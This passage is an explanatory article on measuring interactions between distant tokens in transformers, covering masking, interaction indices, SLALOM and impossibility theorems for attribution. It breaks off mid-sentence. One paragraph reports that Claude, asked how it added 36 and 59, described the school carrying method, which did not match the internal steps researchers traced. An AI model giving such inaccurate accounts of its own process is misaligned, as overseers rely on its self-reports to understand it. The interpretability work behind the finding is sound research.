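# Explaining interactions between distant tokens in transformers, and whether attribution reflects how the models decide

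## What does it mean for distant tokens to interact, and for an explanation to be faithful?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude. It receives text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word, and computes an output from them, such as the next token or a verdict on whether a film review is favourable. The details of this computation are learned in training rather than written by a programmer, so researchers have built methods that try to explain individual outputs afterwards. Many of these methods produce attributions, which are numbers meant to measure how much each token contributed to the output.

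A single score per token is a poor way to describe what transformers do well, because their outputs often depend on combinations of words. The parts of a combination can be far apart, such as a pronoun and a name two paragraphs earlier, or two sentences from different documents that answer a question only when taken together. Newer methods therefore score combinations as well as single tokens. It is less clear what these scores are evidence of, because a score may correctly predict how editing the text would change the output and still reveal little about the steps the model took to produce it.

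### How information crosses positions

A transformer first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and from then on keeps one vector for each position in the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer adds its result to the stream, and what it adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write a standard layer as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step:

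h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h stands for the vectors at all positions. After the last layer, the model multiplies a position's vector by a final matrix to get logits, which are raw scores for the possible outputs.

The attention step consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value for that position. To update position t, the head takes the dot product of the query at t with the key at each position s it can draw on, and divides by the square root of the vectors' length d:

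score(t, s) = qₜ · kₛ / √d

The softmax function then exponentiates these scores and divides each exponential by their sum, which gives positive weights that sum to one. Suppose that in a six-word sentence, the score from "fails" to "never" is 2 and the score from "fails" to each of the other five words, including itself, is 0. The exponentials are about 7.4 and 1, so "never" receives about 60% of the weight and each of the others about 8%. The head averages the values with these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the product to the residual stream at "fails".

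The other step, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), operates on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

Attention is the only part of a transformer layer that moves information from one position to another. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with the simplest case, a transformer with no layers. It can predict the next token only from the current one, so at best it learns which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

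Attention can move information from two words to the same position without combining it. Suppose one head moves information from "never" to the final position, another moves information from "fails", both with fixed attention weights, and the model only adds the two. Each word would then have a constant effect on the logits, whatever the other word was. One word's effect can depend on the other only if the model includes a step that is not additive. The MLP's nonlinear function is one such step, and the attention weights are another, since they depend on the product of a query from one position and a key from another. Two distant words can therefore affect the output jointly only if attention moves information between positions, but the model may combine that information later, in an MLP.

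### Masking and the value function

Most methods for finding such joint effects ignore the model's internal workings. They hide parts of the input and record how the output changes. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that judges the sentiment of the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". A word is masked by replacing it with a special mask token. The value function v(S) is the model's output, expressed as a single number, when only the words in the set S remain visible. For sentiment, that number is the logit of the positive class. For generated text, which has no single class to score, it measures how probable the model's original answer remains when part of the input is hidden. The same procedure works with sentences, whole documents or patches of an image.

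The result depends on the baseline, which is whatever replaces a hidden word. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) lists several options, including a vector of zeros, a padding token, and words sampled from a corpus. A model that wasn't trained on text with gaps may behave erratically on it, and the measured change then reflects the unfamiliar input as much as the missing word.

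The table gives invented scores for the four ways of masking "never" and "fails" while the other four words stay visible.

| Visible words of the pair | Input to the model | Invented score |
|---|---|---|
| neither | Her acting (mask) (mask) to impress | 0 |
| "never" alone | Her acting never (mask) to impress | −1 |
| "fails" alone | Her acting (mask) fails to impress | −1 |
| both | Her acting never fails to impress | +2 |

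The pattern is realistic in at least one respect, since Kang and colleagues report that masking "never" turns the score from positive to negative.

The simplest attribution for a word is the drop in score when that word alone is removed, a measurement called ablation. Removing "never" lowers the score from 2 to −1, so "never" receives 2 − (−1) = 3, and "fails" receives 3 in the same way. But if we start with both words hidden and reveal one of them, the score falls from 0 to −1, which would give each word an attribution of −1. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because each word's effect depends on whether the other is present, and a single number per word can't represent that. Kang and colleagues found that methods with one score per word assign positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails", which would puzzle anyone who looked at the words one at a time.

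An interaction is the part of the joint effect that is not the sum of the separate effects. For two words it is

v(both) − v("never" alone) − v("fails" alone) + v(neither)

which here comes to 2 − (−1) − (−1) + 0 = 4. If the two words acted independently, each would lower the score by 1 and the full sentence would score −2. It scores +2, and the interaction is the gap of 4 between those figures. Jumelet and Zuidema cite an older statistical definition that amounts to the same thing: two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Revealing "fails" lowers the score by 1 when "never" is hidden and raises it by 3 when "never" is visible, and the difference between those effects is again 4. With more than two words there are several ways to average over which other words are visible, and each defines a different interaction index.

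The measured interaction also depends on the scale of the value function. Two words whose effects on the logit are additive will generally show some interaction when measured in probabilities, because the conversion from logits to probabilities is nonlinear. An interaction always depends on the chosen output, unit and baseline as well as on the model.

### What distance adds

A long clause can separate the two words, as in "Her acting never, in any of the nine films that she made with three different directors after leaving the stage, fails to impress." Seventeen words now separate "never" from "fails", so their interaction is non-local, meaning that it holds between tokens that are not neighbours. The definition still uses the same four maskings and subtraction, with the clause left visible in all four.

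Finding the interaction is harder, though, because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the length of the text. The short sentence has 15 pairs of words, 5 of them adjacent. The long one has 253, of which 22 are adjacent. A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs, of which 999 are adjacent, and there are many more groups of three or more. Some methods avoid this problem by restricting which words can interact. Jumelet and Zuidema point out that one line of work, built on a technique called contextual decomposition, allows only contiguous groups of words to interact. Such a method could treat "never fails" as a unit in the short sentence, but in the long one it could group the two words only by including everything between them.

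Distance also allows more routes through the network. A head could carry information directly from "never" to "fails". It could also carry the information to the comma or a word in the clause, and a head in a later layer could carry it further. Or separate heads could bring information from both words to the end of the sentence. Any of these routes could produce an interaction of 4. The clause may also matter, for example if it contains another negation, and then the pair alone is not a full explanation.

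### Two kinds of faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two standards that research on explanations often conflates. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Any English speaker will find it convincing that "never" and "fails" belong together, but this is not evidence that the model treats them that way. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement.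 Kang and colleagues show that their interactions match the sentences that human annotators marked as necessary for a question. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, this match is evidence of plausibility, but it does not establish on its own that the model used those sentences.

Jacovi and Goldberg also ask what a model's reasoning process is and how to compare two such processes. They find no standard answer, but later writers have given at least two.

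Behavioural faithfulness means that the explanation correctly predicts how the output changes under a stated set of interventions, such as masking words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines it for a given set of interventions and requires the predicted change to lie within a fixed tolerance of the observed one. It adds that the interventions should be of a kind the model encountered in training, which is meant to avoid the problem of strange baselines. In the invented example, the attributions of 3 for "never" and 3 for "fails" predict exactly what happens when either word is masked alone. Their sum predicts that masking both will lower the score by 6, but it falls by only 2. The error of 4 is exactly the interaction that the single scores left out. The explanation is therefore faithful for masking one word but badly wrong for masking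 both, so anyone who calls it faithful has to say which interventions they mean.

Mechanistic faithfulness also requires the explanation to name the intermediate steps that the model carries out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the term "explanatory faithfulness" for much the same idea. They require an explanation to supply intermediate values for each layer that closely match the model's activations. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, adopt the distinction but doubt that layers are always the right units, since a computation can spread over several layers. They instead require enough detail to reconstruct each component the explanation covers, within a tolerance. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses sorting to show why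 correct outputs are not enough, since many different algorithms turn the same list into the same sorted list. This undermines an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind many existing tests, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.

The terms are not quite settled. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a paper on robots that produce written reasoning, calls the distinction standard but uses "behavioural" only for what one can assess from observed reasoning traces, without interventions. The broader sense, which includes predictions about edited inputs, suits attribution better because masking is an intervention.

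An explanation can be faithful to a model's answers without being faithful to the computation that produces them. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only then converts the sum to a month, February. A small group of 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18 does the adding, and the model uses the same neurons for other tasks that resemble addition. According to a companion article, Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, these neurons compute the sum's remainders after division by several numbers, including 2, 5 and 10, in parallel. Because the model represents the months in a circle, one could also explain its answer as six steps around a twelve-month clock. That explanation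 predicts the right month for every question of this form that the model answers correctly, but it doesn't describe how the model gets there.

The clock explanation is therefore behaviourally faithful on these questions but mechanistically wrong. Masking words would not reveal the error, because on either account the answer depends jointly on "six" and "August", so both predict a strong interaction between the two words. The accounts differ over the intermediate sum of 14, which has no place on a twelve-month clock. The researchers at Goodfire changed that sum inside the network and saw the predicted month change with it. They had to push the activations to many times their natural size, and they call their own account compelling but incomplete. Their intervention is still much better evidence about the mechanism than any number of correct answers, or any score computed from the input alone.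 Barez and colleagues write that input attribution identifies which inputs matter but not the computations that link them to the output.

A plausible explanation can also be unfaithful. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude adds 36 and 59. One internal path estimates the sum while another determines its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. That explanation is easy to believe and gives the right total, but it does not match the steps the researchers traced.

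Both kinds of faithfulness are usually a matter of degree. An explanation loses information by simplifying, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that it will always differ from the model on some inputs. If one counterexample were enough to reject a method, every method would be rejected. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and whether that is enough to be useful. The definitions above mostly allow for degrees too, through tolerances and phrases like "to the extent that", and Olah expects mechanistic faithfulness to be more of a spectrum.

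Asking whether an attribution reflects a model's "true decision process" can thus mean asking whether it predicts the model's behaviour or whether it describes the mechanism. An applicant who wants to know which changes to a form would have reversed a decision needs only behavioural faithfulness over those changes. A safety team that wants to know what the model will do in untested situations has more reason to care about the mechanism, because two mechanisms can agree on every familiar input and, as Olah warns, generalise differently beyond them.

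## Can one score per token describe a transformer faithfully?

Single scores failed for "never fails" because the combined effect of the two words is not the sum of their separate effects. Many attribution methods, including the widely used LIME and SHAP, nevertheless rely on addition. LIME hides random sets of words in a text, records the model's outputs and fits a weighted sum to them. The weights are the scores, and the sum serves as a surrogate, a simpler function that approximates the model around one input. SHAP scores each token by how much the output changes when that token is revealed, averaged over all possible orders of revealing the tokens. Its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the full text and its output for the baseline.

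Negation might be a special case, and single scores might still work for most text. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, argue that the problem is general. They prove that a basic transformer cannot compute an additive function of its tokens, apart from trivial cases. An additive function has the form

F(t₁, …, tₙ) = b + w₁(t₁) + … + wₙ(tₙ)

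where F is the log odds of the positive class (its logit minus the logit of the negative class), b is a constant, and wᵢ(tᵢ) is the weight of token tᵢ at position i.

### Repeating a word

The proof starts with a transformer that has one layer and one attention head and classifies a text from the final vector at a single position. The output then depends only on that position's initial vector and the weighted average of values that the attention head adds to it.

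Suppose the text is the word "perfect" repeated k times. Every position starts with the same vector, so every position has the same query, key and value. All the attention scores therefore equal some number s, and the softmax function gives each copy the weight

eˢ / (k · eˢ) = 1/k

The head averages k identical values with these weights and gets that same value whether k is 1 or 30. Since the starting vector is also the same, the rest of the network receives identical inputs and produces an identical output. An additive model's output changes by wⱼ("perfect") when the text grows from j − 1 copies to j, so it can match the network only if that weight is zero at every position after the first. The same argument applies to any other word, which leaves only constants and functions of the first token alone.

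More heads or layers do not help. The same argument applies to each head. After the first layer, all positions still hold identical vectors that do not depend on k, so the argument applies again to the next layer. It also holds for models such as GPT-2, in which a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, because each position's attention weights still sum to one.

The proof leaves out positional embeddings, vectors that practical models add to tokens to mark their place in the text. With them, the copies of "perfect" are no longer identical. Leemann and colleagues reply that the later parts of the network would still have to undo the softmax division for every possible text, which is unrealistic because the number of texts grows exponentially with length and there are known bounds on what a network of BERT's size can represent. This argument about capacity is reasonable but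 weaker than the proof. BERT, an early transformer still common in text classification, also puts a special classification token at the start of each text. The proof treats it as an ordinary token, but in practice it stays the same while the other words repeat, so its share of the attention shrinks as the text grows, which gives the network some information about length.

The theorem depends even more on the requirement that the additive formula hold at every length, from one token up to the model's limit. At a fixed length n, a transformer can be additive. If every attention weight is 1/n, the head outputs the sum of the values divided by the constant n, and the rest of the network can pass that result on unchanged. The theorem therefore applies more directly to explanations that delete words, which changes the length, than to those that replace words with a mask token, which keeps it fixed.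 It also concerns the model's behaviour over all texts, while LIME and SHAP only try to describe its behaviour around one text. It does not estimate how large their errors will be.

### What trained models do

Leemann and colleagues trained BERT, GPT-2 and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), with their positional embeddings intact, on artificial data that followed an additive rule. Each of ten words had a fixed weight, such as 1.5 for "perfect" and −1.5 for "worst", and the sum of the weights in a text set the log odds of a positive label. The texts averaged 15 words. The researchers then tested the models on texts that repeated only the word "perfect", for which the correct log odds rise by 1.5 with each copy. An ordinary fully connected network tracked this increase fairly well, but the transformers' outputs stayed almost constant, regardless of their number of layers.

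When a text only repeated the word "perfect", SHAP scores for BERT and GPT-2 were above the word's true weight of 1.5 in short texts and below it in long ones. This is expected when a nearly constant total is divided among more and more copies. Anyone who used the scores to infer the rule behind the data would get the wrong answer, even though the scores are not wrong about the transformer. Texts made only of "perfect" are very unlike the training data, so this test is weak evidence about ordinary inputs.

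A two-word example shows the same behaviour. The table compares the log odds from a four-layer BERT model with the outputs of an additive model and of SLALOM, an alternative the same researchers propose.

| Text | BERT | Additive model | SLALOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| worst | −2.6 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.6 |
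| worst perfect | 0.0 | −2.6 | −0.05 |

The additive model can match the first four rows exactly, but only with odd weights. "Perfect" must have a weight of 2.5 in first position and 0 in second, while "worst" must have −2.6 in first position and 0.1 in second. These weights imply −2.6 for "worst perfect", but BERT gives 0.0. (The paper prints 2.6, which is the prediction for the opposite order and just as far off.) BERT seems to average the two words' scores rather than add them.

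### A value and an importance for each token

SLALOM, short for Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model, builds this averaging into the surrogate. Each token t has a value v(t), which is the log odds it would produce alone, and an importance s(t), which sets its weight against other tokens:

F(t₁, …, tₙ) = α₁v(t₁) + … + αₙv(tₙ), where αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / (exp(s(t₁)) + … + exp(s(tₙ)))

In one film review, Leemann and colleagues found that "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so other words easily outweighed it. Strongly positive and strongly negative words both had high importance but values of opposite sign. A single score per token would have to merge value and importance.

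Transformers can represent any function of this form, and one can recover the values and importances from the outputs. Running the model on a single token gives that token's value. Running it on a pair then gives the relative importance of the two tokens, provided that their values differ. For "worst perfect", the weight α on "perfect" must satisfy

2.5α − 2.6(1 − α) = 0.0

which gives α ≈ 0.51. The difference in importance is log(0.51/0.49), or about 0.04, so the two words count almost equally. Adding the same constant to every importance changes nothing, so SLALOM fixes their sum. A vocabulary of N tokens then needs N single-token runs and N − 1 pairs, or 2N − 1 runs in total. This guarantee applies only when the model really is a SLALOM. When the researchers trained a two-layer DistilBERT on data generated by a SLALOM, they recovered parameters close to the original ones.

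Real models only approximate this form, some more closely than others. On fresh texts from the artificial additive data, SLALOM's predictions for a one-layer BERT had a mean squared error of 0.07, against 0.26 for a linear surrogate. For a two-layer GPT-2, SLALOM was barely better, at 0.22 against 0.25. Leemann and colleagues also removed up to ten random tokens from real reviews and compared the predicted change in output with the observed one. The version of SLALOM designed for this purpose had up to 70% less error than the next best method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output backwards through the network.

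Single scores do better when the task is only to rank tokens. On a standard test that edits a text token by token in the order of the scores, SLALOM and SHAP both averaged 0.032, where lower is better. LIME averaged 0.094, mostly because it did badly on GPT-2. A single score per token can therefore be adequate for finding the most influential words but a poor guide to how much the output will change when several of them are removed.

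SLALOM has its own structural limit. The weights αᵢ are positive and sum to one, so the output is a weighted average and must lie between the lowest and the highest token value. Two words with negative values can never produce a positive score together. The denominator of the weights is always positive, so the sign of the output is the sign of

exp(s(t₁))v(t₁) + … + exp(s(tₙ))v(tₙ)

and this sum is additive. SLALOM allows tokens to dilute one another, but it decides between positive and negative by adding up one number per token.

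SLALOM cannot reproduce the pattern of "never fails". If revealing either word alone moves the score from 0 to −1, then revealing both must also leave it below zero, for any choice of values and importances. SLALOM also ignores word order, so it makes the same prediction wherever "never" appears. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover the meaning of phrases, clauses or sentences.

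Although the formula looks much like an attention head, the importances are not the model's real attention weights. The researchers fit them to the outputs of the whole network and test them by removing tokens. This is evidence that the importances are faithful to the model's behaviour when tokens are removed, but it does not show that any head computes this average.

### Identical scores for models that behave differently

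Many users of attribution don't need precise predictions. They want to know whether an input matters, or in which direction to change it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examine whether scores can answer even these simpler questions. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

- Completeness means that the scores sum to the model's output for the input, minus its average output over the baseline.
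- Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, the score of an input depends only on its own function.

SHAP has both properties, and Integrated Gradients has them under mild conditions. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's rate of change along a straight line from a baseline to the input.

A loan model that depends only on credit score gives an applicant a 0.6 probability of approval, and its average over the baseline applicants is 0.4. Completeness requires the credit score's attribution to be 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The attribution is the same whether a slightly higher credit score would raise or lower this applicant's probability, as long as the average stays at 0.4. We can always keep it there by changing the model's outputs for applicants with very different credit scores.

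The proof generalises this construction. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution, Bilodeau and colleagues build a model that has both. They keep the chosen behaviour near the input and adjust the function's slope further away until the baseline average produces the chosen attribution. Linearity lets them extend the result to several inputs by adding up separate functions of this kind.

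Suppose now that someone uses attributions to decide whether a model has one behaviour or another, for example rising or falling. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability of not reporting it when the first is present. Both are worst cases over all the models in question. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

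A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so in the worst case no rule based on the attributions can beat guessing. The theorem assumes continuous inputs, a baseline that includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest, and a class of models that includes simple piecewise linear functions. Neural networks of moderate size meet the last condition.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to three tasks. The first is to tell whether small changes to an input affect the output at all. The plain gradient, which measures the rate of change at the input, always succeeds at this task for sufficiently small changes, while complete and linear methods can fail. The second is algorithmic recourse, where an applicant wants to know whether to raise or lower some quantity to get a better decision. The third is to detect spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray that should not influence a diagnosis.

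A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether the models people train behave this badly, but two kinds of evidence suggest that the problem is common. In a simple family of polynomial models with one random coefficient, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the model's local change more than a quarter of the time. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were also close to guessing in almost all tests of recourse and spurious features, which used neural networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. Simpler local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The experiments did not include text datasets or transformers.

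They propose defining the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs. To test whether an input matters, one can change it at random many times and see whether the output ever changes. This test never flags an input that doesn't matter, and its sensitivity approaches 1 as the number of runs grows, provided the output cannot change arbitrarily fast. For ten inputs that may each vary by 5%, detecting an output change of more than 1% with over 90% sensitivity takes roughly 20,000 runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together.

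Masked text differs from this setting because each token has only two states, visible or hidden. In a purely additive model, a word's score is therefore exactly the effect of masking it, but interactions bring the problem back. In the invented example, SHAP gives "never" a score of 1, the average of −1 (its effect when revealed first) and 3 (its effect when revealed second), and it gives "fails" the same score. SHAP would also give each word a score of 1 in a second model that outputs 0 with both words hidden, 1 with only one visible and 2 with both visible. Masking "never" lowers the first model's output from 2 to −1, reversing the verdict, but lowers the second's only from 2 to 1. The SHAP scores don't distinguish the two models, but a single run on the sentence with "never" masked would.

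### Rankings across equally good models

A more recent result concerns only the order of the scores. Its starting point is that training can produce many different models that perform about equally well. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines the Rashomon set as all models whose loss (their error on the data) lies within a chosen tolerance of the best, and notes that two such models may explain the same prediction differently. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this observation into a theorem about rankings, with three definitions:

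- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one input above another whenever the model's attribution for the first is larger.
- It is stable if it is the same for all the models.
- It is complete if it decides every pair of inputs, without ties. This is unrelated to the completeness property of SHAP.

The theorem applies when inputs are collinear (strongly correlated) and equally good models order them in opposite ways. Suppose income and debt ratio are such a pair in a lending dataset. Income has the higher attribution in one model, and debt ratio does in another. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say income. A stable ranking must then put income first for both models, which makes it unfaithful to the second. No ranking can therefore be complete, stable and faithful at the same time.

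Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer, and the logic is hard to dispute. They also measured how often equally good models disagree in practice. They trained 20 tree-based models on each of 77 public datasets. In 68% of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated inputs changed order of importance in more than 10% of the models. In a simulated lending system with 25 models, the main reason given for rejection depended on the model for 43% of rejected applicants. However, correlation alone does not make the order unstable. Real data from the lender Lending Club contained correlated inputs but no unstable pairs, because the correlated inputs differed clearly in importance.

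Caraker and colleagues write that the theorem characterises the Rashomon set and not a single deployed model, so it does not limit what one can say about one fixed model. With only one model, stability is automatic, and sorting its attributions gives a faithful ranking that is complete unless some scores tie. Difficulty arises when someone retrains the model, compares it with another, or treats its ranking as a fact about the data. The proposed solution is to average SHAP scores over many models and accept ties between interchangeable inputs. This gives a more stable account of what such models tend to learn, but it may misdescribe the model that made a particular decision.

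"Faithful" also has a narrow meaning here. A ranking is faithful if it agrees with the attributions, even when the attributions misrepresent the model, so the theorem is compatible with every failure described above. It also differs from the earlier theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which is about what users can infer from attribution scores that are complete and linear. Caraker and colleagues summarise that earlier theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, which is incorrect because SHAP has both.

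The evidence for transformers is thin. Caraker and colleagues trained DistilBERT on film-review sentences with five random seeds and ranked tokens by the attention they received. About 14.5% of neighbouring token pairs were unstable, including the pair "not" and "bad". With only five models, one that ranks a pair differently is enough to exceed the 10% threshold. The researchers call this evidence preliminary and note that attention weights are not SHAP values.

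### Do interaction scores avoid these limits?

Interaction scores solve the immediate problem with "never fails". A constant, one score per word and one score for the pair can reproduce all four outputs in the invented example exactly. But the argument from repetition still applies to some models with pair scores. Suppose that every copy of a word contributes w and every pair of copies contributes u, wherever they stand. A text with k copies then has the output

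b + k·w + u·k(k − 1)/2

For this to be the same with one, two and three copies, both w and u must be zero. Adding scores for groups of three only moves the contradiction to four copies, and adding larger groups moves it further. Scores that also depend on position can avoid this contradiction, because a pair's score can cancel the extra weight of each new copy.

Averaging can also produce interactions that have little to do with meaning. Take the text "perfect perfect movie" and a model that simply averages token values, with 2.5 for "perfect" and 0 for "movie". Deleting both copies of "perfect" leaves an output of 0, deleting one leaves 1.25, and the full text gives about 1.67. The interaction between the two copies is

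1.67 − 1.25 − 1.25 + 0 ≈ −0.83

Replacing the deleted words with a mask token of value 0 instead keeps the length fixed. The outputs are then 0, 0.83 and 1.67, and the interaction disappears. An interaction measured by deletion may therefore arise only because attention is shared among more tokens. The model really does behave this way, but this is not evidence that it has combined two words into a new meaning.

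The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues extends almost unchanged to interaction scores when inputs are continuous. The models in its proof are sums of separate functions, so they contain no interactions. Any interaction method that gives zero in such cases would give zero for all of them, and the extra scores could not help a user tell them apart. For masked text, however, a complete set of interaction scores, one for every group of tokens, determines the output for every possible masking, so two models that respond differently to masking cannot share it. Computing that set exactly takes 2ⁿ runs for n tokens, as many as testing every masking directly. Practical methods keep only some of the groups, so different models can again share the same scores. Even a complete set would not show what happens when someone replaces "never" with "rarely", because neither the scores nor the maskings behind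 them involve "rarely".

The ranking theorem extends to interactions, with the same three-way contradiction, if equally good models disagree about which of two token pairs interacts more strongly. Such disagreement is plausible when a text contains redundant evidence, such as two separate negations that each settle the verdict, but Caraker and colleagues tested only the order of single inputs. The contradiction does not arise when ranking interactions within one fixed model.

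## How is an interaction between tokens defined and measured?

Four runs of the model were enough to find an interaction of 4 between "never" and "fails", because the other four words stayed visible throughout. In a longer text, the same subtraction can give a different result for every choice of visible words. If S is a set of visible tokens that includes neither i nor j, the interaction between i and j in that context is

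Δᵢⱼ(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

In a text of n tokens, each pair has 2ⁿ⁻² contexts. An interaction index is a rule for combining these values into one score.

Suppose a model answers a question by combining four sentences from different parts of a long document. Its score is 60 when all four are visible and 0 when any is hidden. The interaction between any two of these sentences is 60 when the other two are visible and 0 otherwise. Interaction indices combine these two values in different ways.

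### Averages over contexts

Most indices build on the Shapley value, the average over random orders that SHAP uses to score tokens. It comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. For token i it is

φᵢ = Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / (n · C(n − 1, |S|))

The sum covers every set S that does not include i, |S| is the number of tokens in S, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For both "never" and "fails", the two possible sets each have a weight of 1/2, so each word gets the SHAP score of 1 found earlier.

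The Shapley interaction index averages the interactions in a similar way:

Σ Δᵢⱼ(S) / ((n − 1) · C(n − 2, |S|))

It measures how strongly two tokens interact when the number of other visible tokens is equally likely to be anything from none to all of them. The Banzhaf interaction index gives every context the same weight:

Σ Δᵢⱼ(S) / 2ⁿ⁻²

The Banzhaf interaction index is the average interaction Δ between two tokens when each of the other tokens is independently shown or hidden with equal probability. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) treats the Shapley and Banzhaf indices as members of one family of weighted sums. The family also covers groups of three or more tokens, for which Δ is a longer alternating sum.

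For two of the four sentences, only the context in which both others are visible contributes to the score. The Shapley index gives that context a weight of 1/3 and the Banzhaf index a weight of 1/4, so the scores are 20 and 15. The choice of index matters more in long texts. With 1,000 tokens, tossing a coin for each one almost always leaves between 450 and 550 visible, so the Banzhaf index describes the model's behaviour on text with about half its words missing. The Shapley index gives far more weight to nearly complete text, but also to nearly empty text.

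### One term for each group

The Möbius transform does not average over contexts. It assigns a term to every group of tokens:

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), summed over all subsets T of S

A group's term is the output when only that group is visible, minus the terms of all the smaller groups inside it. "Never" and "fails" each have a term of −1, and the pair's term, which is its interaction, is 4. Adding the terms of all the visible groups gives the output, so the full sentence scores 0 − 1 − 1 + 4 = 2.

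In the example with four sentences, the group of four has a term of 60 and every other group has a term of 0. These terms describe the model exactly, but someone who computed them only for single sentences and pairs would get only zeros.

The Fourier transform over masks also assigns a number to every group, but each number draws on all 2ⁿ outputs:

F(S) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| · v(T), summed over all sets T of visible tokens

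Here |S ∩ T| is the number of visible tokens in the group S. A Fourier coefficient measures how the output depends on whether that number is even or odd. It is half the difference between the average output when the number is even and the average when it is odd. For "never" and "fails" together, the output averages 1 when neither or both words are visible (even) and −1 when only one is visible (odd), so the coefficient is 1.

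| Visible words of the pair | Output | Möbius term | Fourier coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "never" | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| "fails" | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| both | 2 | 4 | 1 |

A single word's Fourier coefficient is negative when revealing the word raises the output on average, because the odd cases are those in which the word is visible. A coefficient of −0.5 means an average rise of 1. Multiplying F(S) by (−2)^|S| gives the Banzhaf index, which is 1 for each word and 4 for the pair. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) prints a factor of −2 for groups of every size, but this is correct only for single tokens and would give −2 for the pair.

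Kang and colleagues use the Fourier transform because it is less sensitive to noise. The Möbius term for ten tokens adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so small errors can build up, whereas a Fourier coefficient is an average. They also derive formulas that convert Fourier coefficients into all the indices described here. Their method relies on most coefficients being close to zero, but how many are depends on the transform. The model that needs four sentences has only one nonzero Möbius term, while all 16 of its Fourier coefficients are nonzero, at 3.75 or −3.75. Whether a model appears to use only a few interactions therefore depends partly on which transform is used.

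### Dividing a large interaction among pairs

People can rarely read thousands of terms for large groups, so most explanations cover only single tokens and pairs. Any interaction among three or more tokens must then be included in the pair scores or left out. With two further indices, the scores for single tokens and pairs add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the full text and the fully masked text.

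The Shapley-Taylor index gives each single token its own Möbius term and divides the term of each larger group equally among the pairs in that group. It measures how much of the total belongs to a pair if single tokens receive credit only for what they do alone. Faith-Shap instead finds the constant, token scores and pair scores that together best predict the model's output over all masks. It gives the most weight to masks that hide very few or nearly all of the tokens.

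All of these indices can be written as sums of Möbius terms. They differ only in the share of m(T) that each pair receives from a group T of t tokens.

| Index | Share of m(T) for each pair in T | Score for two of the four sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Möbius | 1 if t = 2, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2 / (t(t − 1)) | 10 |
| Banzhaf | 1 / 2ᵗ⁻² | 15 |
| Faith-Shap | 6 / (t(t + 1)) | 18 |
| Shapley | 1 / (t − 1) | 20 |

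For "never" and "fails" all five give 4, because no other words vary.

Faith-Shap's six pair scores add up to 108, so it needs negative scores for the single sentences to bring the total back to 60. Each sentence gets −12, from the formula

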